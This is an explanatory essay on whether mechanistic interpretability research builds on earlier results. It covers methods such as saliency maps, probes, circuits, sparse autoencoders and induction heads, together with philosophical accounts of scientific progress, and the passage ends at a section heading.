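# Is interpretability research cumulative, and how could we tell?

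## What interpretability researchers study, and why the question arises

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Developers design a training process instead of writing the function by hand, and they almost never understand the inner workings of the capabilities that process produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

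Some researchers want to close this gap out of curiosity. Others want to control networks better, or hope to catch deception and dangerous abilities that tests of a system's answers would miss. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effort back to the 1980s and dates the start of modern work to soon after deep learning's first practical successes in the early 2010s. That is long enough to ask whether the results have built on one another or whether each new method has simply replaced the last.

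### What a trained network contains

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called the neuron's activation. With weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, while the inputs 1 and 4 give −2, which becomes 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with the input.

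Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in the text, and every layer adds to those numbers twice. The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes how much weight to give every position it can draw on, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second addition comes from a block of ordinary neurons, which processes each position separately. Because the layers only add to the numbers, the final values are roughly a sum of contributions from the heads and blocks, and researchers can study what any one of them added.

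Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print every weight, record every activation and repeat the run at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) asked why such complete access still does not feel like understanding. They explain this in terms of compression. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines well enough. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain why it labels one picture a cat and another a dog except by pointing at them.

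Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short recipe for Go, and any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. If a network trained on photographs or language is more like Go, a short and accurate account of it may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording leave the possibility open, but they set a demanding standard, under which a good enough description would let people write a capable network directly, without training. Sharkey and colleagues use a less demanding definition of understanding, which is knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Under that definition, the partial explanations that the field mostly produces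 can still be worth having.

### Four families of methods

The saliency map is the oldest of the four. It is a picture, or a list of scores, that marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the standard version for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and they started from a case where the answer is easy. Suppose the score for "dog" were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values,

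S(I) = w · I + b,

where I is the image, w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight would then measure its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel, so they used the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, taken at the particular image: how much the "dog" score would move if that pixel changed slightly. The map shows the size of these derivatives, and on a photograph of a dog in a garden one hopes to see the bright patch fall on the dog. Saliency spread quickly after 2013. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), whose *Mechanistic?* is a short history of the field, it was the dominant interpretability method in computer vision by 2020.

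Saliency maps concern the input, while probes examine the layers between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that labels texts as positive or negative. A researcher records its activations at some layer, then trains a second, much simpler model to tell from those activations alone whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe does well, the layer contains information about parts of speech, but the probe can't show whether the network uses that information to judge the text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without disturbing it. The first studies of this kind appeared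 in 2015, and probing flourished from 2016 to 2019, especially among language researchers.

Circuits became prominent with the publication of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. In one of the essay's examples, a neuron that responds to cars draws on neurons in earlier layers that respond to windows and wheels. The weights favour windows in the upper part of the neuron's field of view and wheels in the lower part, so a person can read them as a rule. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this sort of work from saliency maps. From 2021, its practitioners moved from images to language models.

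Circuit analysis works best when each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot examine individually.

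To explain why training would produce neurons like that, Olah and colleagues proposed a hypothesis they named superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. (A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network represents internally; researchers do not agree on a more exact definition.) Suppose the activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and each of three features has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is present at full strength, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without confusion if only one is present at a time. When two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only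 if features seldom occur together. In larger spaces, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows enormously. Researchers still dispute the evidence for this hypothesis.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

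h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, each φ is a dictionary entry, and each α is the strength of that entry on the current input. The SAE is trained to make the sum match h closely while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers call the entries latents to avoid assuming that they are the network's own features. Ideally, an SAE applied to the layer with the cat-and-car neuron would have one latent for cat faces and another for car fronts. Use of SAEs grew quickly in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described the group of methods that includes SAEs as the most popular for splitting a network into parts without labelled data.

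### Interventions and faithfulness

A highlighted region of an image, an accurate probe or a latent that looks interpretable can be convincing even if it has little to do with how the network produces its answer. To check, researchers intervene on the network by changing an internal component and observing the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the basic procedure. The experimenter runs the network normally up to the chosen component, replaces that component's value, and runs the rest of the computation with the new value.

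Ablation means overwriting the value to remove the information it carried. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, including setting the value to zero, to its average, or to what it was on some other input. Patching means inserting the value from another input that the experimenter chose for comparison. The two overlap, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some authors use "activation patching" for both.

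Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a sentence-completion task in *Interpretability in the Wild* that illustrates the procedure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the prompt as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the correct continuation is "John". Suppose a researcher copies one attention head's value from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "John" to "Mary", that head's value was sufficient to change the answer. The researcher can also copy the head's value from the second run into the first. If the first prompt then loses its correct answer, the head's original value was necessary.

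*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that these two experiments can lead to different conclusions. If two heads can each do the job alone, overwriting one breaks nothing because the other still works, but restoring either one repairs a broken run. A researcher who ran only the overwriting experiment would conclude that neither head matters.

Researchers use interventions to test an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation the network performs. To check a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues added two criteria, completeness (the circuit includes everything the network uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing unnecessary). To check an SAE, researchers replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse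 the network performs. These checks compare outputs, and Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can run quite different computations. So although a poor score is strong evidence against an explanation, a good score doesn't rule out other explanations.

### The worry

In a 2025 online comment, the researcher Zach Furman bluntly criticized the field's record. Saliency maps, the dissection of single neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each attracted great enthusiasm, Furman wrote, then stalled when follow-up work showed the supposed insight to be mostly noise, easy to fake, or valid only in hand-picked settings. On this view, the field may even be going backwards, because researchers spend their time debunking results instead of adding to them.

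Furman attributes the problem to the lack of a shared benchmark. Researchers who build more capable systems have public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs used to score how accurately image classifiers label them. An idea that fails to raise the score soon disappears, however attractive it looked. These researchers can get away with weak statistics because the benchmark exposes their mistakes. Interpretability has no shared measure of how well someone has understood a network, so a bad idea can persist for years. As a cautionary example, Furman cites a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience tools, including ablation, to an old microprocessor whose design is completely known. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

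A commenter suggested that researchers could make a scoreboard out of networks whose mechanism they already know. Furman welcomed the idea but saw a dilemma. If the network learns in a realistic way, nobody can be certain which algorithm it learned, but if the experimenter forces a particular algorithm on it, it may no longer resemble the networks people want to understand.

The complaint about evaluation is older than Furman's comment. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that even complete information about artificial networks had not produced a meaningful understanding of them or a suitable benchmark for such understanding. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field did not agree on how to judge its work, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still ranked evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

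Still, the lack of a leaderboard is weaker evidence than it may seem, since most natural sciences don't have one either. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits can meet the ordinary scientific standard of falsifiability, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Furman also recommended borrowing standards from physics or neuroscience, and conceded that the verdict on the three methods was perhaps a bit harsh, since SAEs might still hold promise and studying neurons was still useful in some cases. Results can also remain sound after the method that produced them falls out of fashion.

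Philosophers of science have more than one account of progress, but we can apply three tests to interpretability research without choosing among those accounts. The reuse test is whether later work depends on earlier findings, so that it would fail or need redoing if those findings were false. The refutation test is whether researchers find out which of their claims are false and stop relying on them. The prediction test is whether an explanation correctly predicts network behaviour that researchers did not use to form the explanation.

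## What it means for a science to be cumulative

In the oldest sense, a science is cumulative if each generation adds new truths to those it inherited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) traces this view to the seventeenth century and says that philosophers did not challenge it effectively until the 1960s and 1970s. The history of atomic theory shows why they challenged it. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Thomson found electrons inside them, which he pictured as spread evenly through a positively charged mass. Rutherford then concluded that most of an atom's mass sits in a small nucleus, and Bohr and Schrödinger changed the picture again. Most people regard each step as an improvement. Yet, as Dellsén points out in *Scientific Progress*, all of these theories except perhaps the last are strictly false, so the progress cannot simply have been an accumulation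 of true theories.

### Four accounts of progress

Philosophers have four main proposals for what did grow. The truthlikeness account, which goes back to Karl Popper, holds that science progresses when a theory gives way to one that is closer to the truth. Its defenders give each theory T a score between 0 and 1, written Tr(T, C*), for how well it matches the complete truth C*. Nobody has C* to compare with, so scientists can only estimate the score. They average it over the possibilities C₁, C₂ and so on, in proportion to how probable the evidence E makes each one:

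expected truthlikeness of T = P(C₁|E) · Tr(T, C₁) + P(C₂|E) · Tr(T, C₂) + …

A step can therefore look like progress on the evidence without being progress. Adding a true statement to a theory can even move it further from the truth. Suppose there are 8 planets, and astronomers have a theory that there are either 9 or 20. If they add the true statement that there are either 8 or 20, the combined theory implies that there are 20.

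On this account, a circuit description that missed half the relevant attention heads would count as progress if it replaced one that named the wrong heads. But the philosopher David Miller argued that the ranking of two false theories can depend on the language used to state them. This makes the account harder to apply to interpretability, where some researchers describe a network in terms of neurons and others in terms of SAE latents.

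Larry Laudan, building on Thomas Kuhn, defined progress without reference to truth, as solving more problems, or more important ones, and leaving fewer unsolved, judged by the standards of the researchers' own tradition. Bohr's theory of the atom was progress in this sense because it explained why hydrogen gives off radiation only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. On this view SAEs were progress as soon as researchers judged that they helped with polysemantic neurons, and an agreed definition of "feature" would be progress even without new experiments. The philosopher Alexander Bird objects that this view also rewards solutions to problems that aren't real. In the fourteenth century Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory of how it does so would count as progress for Laudan. Similarly, if features in networks turn out not to overlap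 in the way the superposition hypothesis describes, some of the work on untangling them will have addressed a problem that didn't exist.

Bird holds that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, and that scientists know a claim only if it is true, they believe it and the evidence supports it. The French scientist René Blondlot announced the discovery of "N-rays" after unreliable, subjective observations. Bird says the announcement would not have been progress even if the rays had existed. Likewise, a correct guess about a neuron from a few striking pictures would add nothing until someone tested it. Past theories of the atom are harder for Bird to account for, because they were false and nobody can know a false theory. He answers that scientists knew only that these theories were approximately right. Critics reply that at the time nobody could say how large the margin of error had to be.

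Dellsén defends the fourth account, on which science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain correctly, or predict reliably, more than they could before. They need not have good evidence yet. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, with a theory of heat that was still speculative, and Dellsén counts this as progress. People can also gain knowledge without understanding. Around Berlin, births outside hospitals rose and fell with the number of storks, but someone who learns this understands neither births nor storks any better. An accurate probe may also add knowledge without understanding, if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Bird counters that astronomers make progress even when they merely catalogue stars, and compiling large dictionaries of latents could count as progress for the same reason.

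### Replacing a method without losing ground

These accounts are ways to judge one step at a time, but the complaint about interpretability is that whole methods are adopted and then abandoned. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) deals with change on that scale. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which includes theories, instruments, values and model solutions that show what good work looks like. They use the paradigm to solve puzzles rather than testing it, and the solutions accumulate. When a result doesn't fit the paradigm (an anomaly), they ignore it or explain it away if they can. Once enough troublesome anomalies have built up, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, which may end in a revolution and a new paradigm.

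The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that after a revolution, scientists may be unable to explain something their predecessors had explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Kuhn still thought that revolutions bring progress, because nobody would adopt a new paradigm unless it kept much of the old one's power to solve problems. So interpretability may be cumulative even though SAEs displaced the study of single neurons, depending on how much researchers could still explain after the change.

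Imre Lakatos wanted to distinguish productive persistence from stubbornness. He judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a hard core. Scientists protect the core with a belt of extra assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. When a planet strayed from its expected path, for instance, Newtonian astronomers could keep the law of gravity and look for another body pulling on the planet. Lakatos accepted this as long as the adjusted theories predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true. He called such a programme progressive. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions or keeps getting them wrong, and its defenders patch it to fit facts after they are discovered.

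The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of his favourite examples of successful prediction. Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and Einstein's theory implied that the apparent distance between two stars would change during a solar eclipse. Polysemantic neurons gave interpretability researchers a problem like that of the astronomers whose planet strayed from its predicted path. The superposition hypothesis let them keep the idea that networks are built out of features while giving up the idea that features match neurons. By Lakatos's standard, this was only a patch until it led to a successful prediction of something new. His verdicts were always provisional, though, because he allowed that a degenerating programme can recover.

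### Four fates of a claim

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that researchers in much of his field abandoned theories without confirming or refuting them. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) describes what usually happens to a theory in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology. People are enthusiastic about the theory and apply it widely. Negative and inconsistent results come in, the theory's supporters make excuses, and eventually people lose interest. When Meehl was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of "level of aspiration", the idea that people differ in what they demand or expect of themselves. By the 1970s some textbooks did not mention it, though nobody had refuted it or built it into a larger theory.

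Meehl put part of the blame on significance tests. In these fields, Meehl argued, the hypothesis of no difference between two groups is almost always false, so a large enough study will find a difference whether or not the theory behind it is right. Finding one therefore barely tests a theory that predicts only "some difference". Meehl wanted theories to predict numbers, or at least the shape of a curve. The claim that a network component "matters" for a task has the same weakness if ablating almost any component would change the output a little. Meehl also conceded that people are very hard to study and listed 20 reasons, including that nobody may have recorded the decisive events in a person's life. Fewer of these reasons apply to interpretability, because researchers can rerun a network and record everything.

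With Meehl's complaint in mind, we can sort interpretability claims, but not methods, by what became of them. A claim is retained if researchers still rely on it, and refined if they keep it in a corrected form. It is refuted if someone has shown it to be false, and faded if researchers dropped it without a decisive test. Physicists retained Thomson's claim that atoms contain electrons. They refined Dalton's atomic theory by giving up the claim that atoms are indivisible, and they refuted Thomson's claim that an atom's positive charge is spread evenly. In psychology, claims about level of aspiration faded.

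A refutation helps later researchers by leaving fewer possible answers. The philosopher Isaac Levi measured the information in an answer by how many complete answers it rules out. Suppose exactly one of four mechanisms explains how a network does a task, and all four are equally likely. An experiment that eliminates one raises each of the others from 25% to about 33%, and eliminating another raises each of the last two to 50%. If researchers merely lose interest in the first mechanism, all four stay at 25%, and a newcomer who proposes it again must start from scratch.

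The field benefits only if the experiment is good enough to exclude the claim and other researchers hear about it and stop relying on the claim. Dropping a question can also be reasonable, since time is limited and some questions are dull. A neglected idea can also come back. Wegener's theory of continental drift lacked good evidence when he proposed it but later contributed to plate tectonics. It gained standing only when new evidence appeared, and the years of neglect did nothing to help.

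### Papers, tools and usefulness

A field can also grow without learning much. Interpretability is clearly growing. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. But psychologists in the 1960s were busy too, trying to explain the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Meehl quotes a 1973 review of 196 papers on the subject, which found that after ten years the original problem was still unsolved. Together, the papers did cast serious doubt on whether groups are riskier at all, which is a real result and close to a refutation. But counting the papers wouldn't reveal this, because the count would be the same if they had all confirmed the effect.

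Better tools are harder to tell apart from better knowledge, because a new instrument often produces discoveries straight away. Tan (2024) separates the two with a joke in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. A researcher measures a quantity that rises when a physical system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is entropy. The measurements are correct, and a more precise instrument would not help, because the researcher lacks the concept that covers both cases.

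A theory can be useful in practice for a long time and still be wrong. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre, yet his calculations of planetary positions were so successful that Kuhn listed them among his examples of a paradigm. Some philosophers would accept a growing power to predict and control as progress in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reduces scientific progress to technological progress.

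Interpretability researchers are having a similar argument, between a "pragmatic" camp that measures progress by results on practical problems and an "ambitious" camp that wants to understand the network itself. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the practical measure tends to displace the goal of understanding. If interpretability methods must compete with techniques that need fewer resources and ignore a network's internals, the methods that survive will be those that perform best, even if nobody understands the network any better. This is a fair warning about incentives, but it doesn't show that useful work never produces insight. A successful application can be good evidence for an explanation if the application would have failed without that explanation.

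### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

Kuhn thought that a field makes little collective progress before it has its first paradigm, because rival schools spend so much energy arguing about fundamentals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" in this sense. Lee Sharkey, first author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, thinks the description is wrong.

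Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field took almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Researchers in those fields already thought that networks represent things and can spread a representation over many neurons. Neuroscientists were burning or cooling parts of the brain to see what stopped working long before interpretability researchers ablated attention heads. The standard for a publishable finding also carried over. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain in 2005, and interpretability researchers published a similar finding in 2021, a "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network.

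Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm, each a small paradigm of its own. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers set out to show sceptics that neural networks contained any interpretable structure. They succeeded, but polysemantic neurons brought on a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, a detailed study of how small networks overlap their features, and SAEs soon followed. By June 2025 Sharkey believed this wave was also in crisis, because SAEs had accumulated unsolved anomalies and given mixed results in practical use.

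Sharkey suggested parameter decomposition as a possible solution. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey have since applied the approach to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

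If this history is right, interpretability researchers spent years arriving at a problem and a remedy that neuroscientists already knew. Neuroscientists had published on sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, in 1996, and had described neurons with mixed responses by about 1998. Sharkey thinks that knowing the older literature would have saved some time, though not a huge amount.

The researcher Adam Shai agreed with much of this but thought the inherited framework might be at fault. He argued that artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, so if the same approach has not got very far with networks either, the difficulty of the experiments can't be the whole explanation. Sharkey accepted that the framework might be wrong, but replied that we can't infer from neuroscience's slow progress how far away the right one is. Shai also replaced "parameter" with "activation" in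 Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition and found that the passage described existing methods just as well. Sharkey answered that the post had not called the method a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He said the method was mainly meant to fix the second wave's anomalies, so it was bound to resemble the second wave, and that it would probably still make words like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

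Shai's last question was whether the issue was purely semantic. Sharkey was not sure it made much difference to what researchers should do, and added that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

The commenter TsviBT objected by asking what people should call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter, if "pre-paradigmatic" is wrong. Sharkey did not reply, but Tan did, in the longer thread under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, and suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". The response was that a condition shared by several young fields deserves its own word, because having one helps people coordinate and think about the condition's consequences. By then the two sides agreed about the facts. Other commenters raised more substantive points. One, with a background in neuroscience,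 pointed out that ablation is such a basic kind of experiment that almost any science could claim it. Another complained that Sharkey had ignored research on explainable AI, where people had long discussed the same failures. If so, interpretability researchers have been slow to learn even from published refutations.

Williams and colleagues question whether all of the anomalies are real. For example, researchers worry that a larger SAE splits one latent into several narrower ones, but this is a problem only if a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one. Laudan would count it as progress to discover that a problem was never real. But dismissing a problem this way could also be a convenient excuse. By Lakatos's standard, researchers who accept many decompositions should be able to say in advance what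 each will predict.

### Choosing between explanations

Two research teams explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but their proposed mechanisms contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs agreed "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians value accuracy, precise predictions and plausibility given what we already know. Kuhn adds consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. Popper and David Deutsch want explanations to be falsifiable and hard to vary, and Carl Hempel wants them to appeal to general laws.

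They define most of these mathematically. If E is an explanation, its accuracy is the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to build it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they did not have at the time. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction when they train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. Another virtue, co-explanation, concerns results that hang together. For two results x₁ and x₂ it is

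log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) ) ].

Suppose E gives each result a probability of one half. If the results are independent under E, the probability of both is one quarter and the score is log 1, or zero. If E implies that a single mechanism produces both, so that they occur together or not at all, the probability of both is one half and the score is log 2.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. For example, a special case that raises log accuracy by 3 units and complexity by 5 lowers the difference by 2, so it isn't worth adding.

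Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit research does well on accuracy and falsifiability but usually treats each circuit separately, with few general laws for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They worry that SAE explanations are too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary. They also ask whether listing all of a model's features is much different from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They favour compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about how well the network performs. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee with a shorter proof, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

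We can use the virtues to choose between two explanations at a given time, but not to judge whether a field is cumulative. Researchers could choose the better explanation every year without ever using the previous year's choice.

### Where the three tests come from

The reuse test comes from Kuhn's idea of normal science, where solving one puzzle helps with the next, and from Bird's idea of a growing stock of knowledge. A result passes only if later work depends on it, so a courtesy citation doesn't count. The test's weakness is that people can build on a mistake. Researchers on the risky shift for years shared an assumption that turned out to be doubtful.

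The refutation test comes from Popper and Meehl. A field that does well only on this test may have disproved every claim it ever made and have none left. Ruling out three of four candidate mechanisms identifies the right one only if it was among the four. The test also fails to eliminate vague claims, because nobody can work out what would count against them.

The prediction test combines Lakatos's novel facts with Dellsén's account of understanding and with fruitfulness. Lakatos stressed predictions of things nobody had yet observed. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin required only that scientists had not used the result to construct the theory, and this is the sense of novelty that matters for held-out behaviour. The test is demanding, but false theories sometimes pass it, and Peter Vickers argues that successful novel predictions have historically been an unreliable guide to truth. A bare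 correlation can also predict well, as in the stork example. Even a correct explanation that predicts new behaviour adds little to a cumulative science if nobody uses it.

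## First test: are earlier findings reused?

The reuse test counts only dependent reuse, in which a later result relies on an earlier finding being true. An astronomer who works out a star's mass from the orbit of its companion relies on the law of gravity in this way. If the law were false, the mass would be wrong and someone would have to redo the work. Mentioning Newton in an introduction doesn't count, because no result depends on the mention.

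Interpretability researchers often use each other's work without depending on it in this way. They may cite a finding as background or to dispute it, or they may borrow its vocabulary. Many use the term "residual stream" for the running list of numbers that a transformer's layers add to, and the term would be just as useful if every claim made with it were wrong. They may also share software, such as TransformerLens, a code library for studying language models. It can score attention heads for a certain copying behaviour, and it would calculate the scores just as well if those heads did nothing of interest.

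### What citations can and can't show

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure how much interpretability has influenced the rest of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences, plus the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. Their category "interpretability and analysis" includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, even if it never examines the inside of a network. For papers from outside the two conferences, they used a classifier to predict the research area from the title and abstract. It was 78.1% and 87.8% accurate on two test sets.

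A few famous papers can dominate a simple citation count, so the team used the citation success index. For two research areas A and B, this is the probability that a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B of the same year. A score of 50% means neither area has an advantage. Interpretability scored 57.1% against machine translation in 2023, and only the conference tracks on ethics and on large language models came out ahead of it that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the area, but the same is true of other areas.

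The team also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and can't do, compared with 91% and 77% of people in the field. Only nine respondents said it had no effect on their work. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. The sample may well have over-represented people who like the subject, and 41% of respondents were PhD students.

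Finally, two of the researchers annotated 556 papers by hand, using titles and abstracts: the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, and 456 outside papers that the database Semantic Scholar marks as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods, which counts against the complaint that nobody builds anything with interpretability research. But 28 of the 50 most-cited outside papers were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings without being driven by them. That conclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the other 22 papers were highly influenced by interpretability work.

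Even a paper labeled "highly influenced" by an earlier one may not depend on its findings. In one of the team's examples, new methods for reducing bias cite datasets for measuring stereotypes. These methods depend on the datasets being good measures, but not necessarily on any finding about how networks work. The graph also starts from two conferences, so it misses much of the research on circuits and SAEs, which often appears at machine-learning conferences or on blogs.

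A larger or cleaner citation graph would still count a citation that corrects a finding the same as one that relies on it. Totals can also hide how narrow the influence is. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers on explaining AI systems and found that a single article received 44% of the citations from the computer science papers to the law papers. Once a finding is common knowledge, people may also depend on it without citing it. To find out whether later studies depend on a finding, we have to read them and ask which of their conclusions would fail if the finding were wrong.

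### How induction heads work

Induction heads are a good case to work through, because later researchers have both relied on them and corrected the original claims about them. Suppose a language model is reading a story in which "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, and it reaches the word "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley":

1. At the first "Dursley", the head in the earlier layer copies information from the word just before. The list of numbers for "Dursley" now includes a record that "Mrs" came before it.
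2. At the second "Mrs", the head in the later layer searches the text for a position whose record matches the current word. It finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" as the next word.

The later head is the induction head. It needs the earlier head's output, so a standard transformer with only one layer can't contain one. The rule works for any pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), including pairs the model has never seen together, so researchers test for it with random text. As Şahin, Feucht and colleagues define it in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the "prefix-matching" score of a head, on a random sequence of s tokens followed by a repeat of the sequence, is

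score = [ A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s) ] / (s − 1),

where A(p, q) is the share of its attention that the head at position p gives to position q. Position s+1 holds the second copy of the first token, for example, and position 2 holds the token that followed the first copy. A head that always looks in exactly the right place scores 1.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Their score for this ability was the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. Loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from under 0.15 to about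 0.4 early in training. A score of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Afterwards, the models were better at finishing the word "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

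Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. They changed the key k at position j to

k′ⱼ = c · kⱼ + (1 − c) · kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets c, a number between 0 and 1 for each head. Every head could now see which token came before each position, without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models should show it sooner, and both of these happened. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

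Olsson and colleagues did no such removal experiments on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and much else possible.

### What later work corrected

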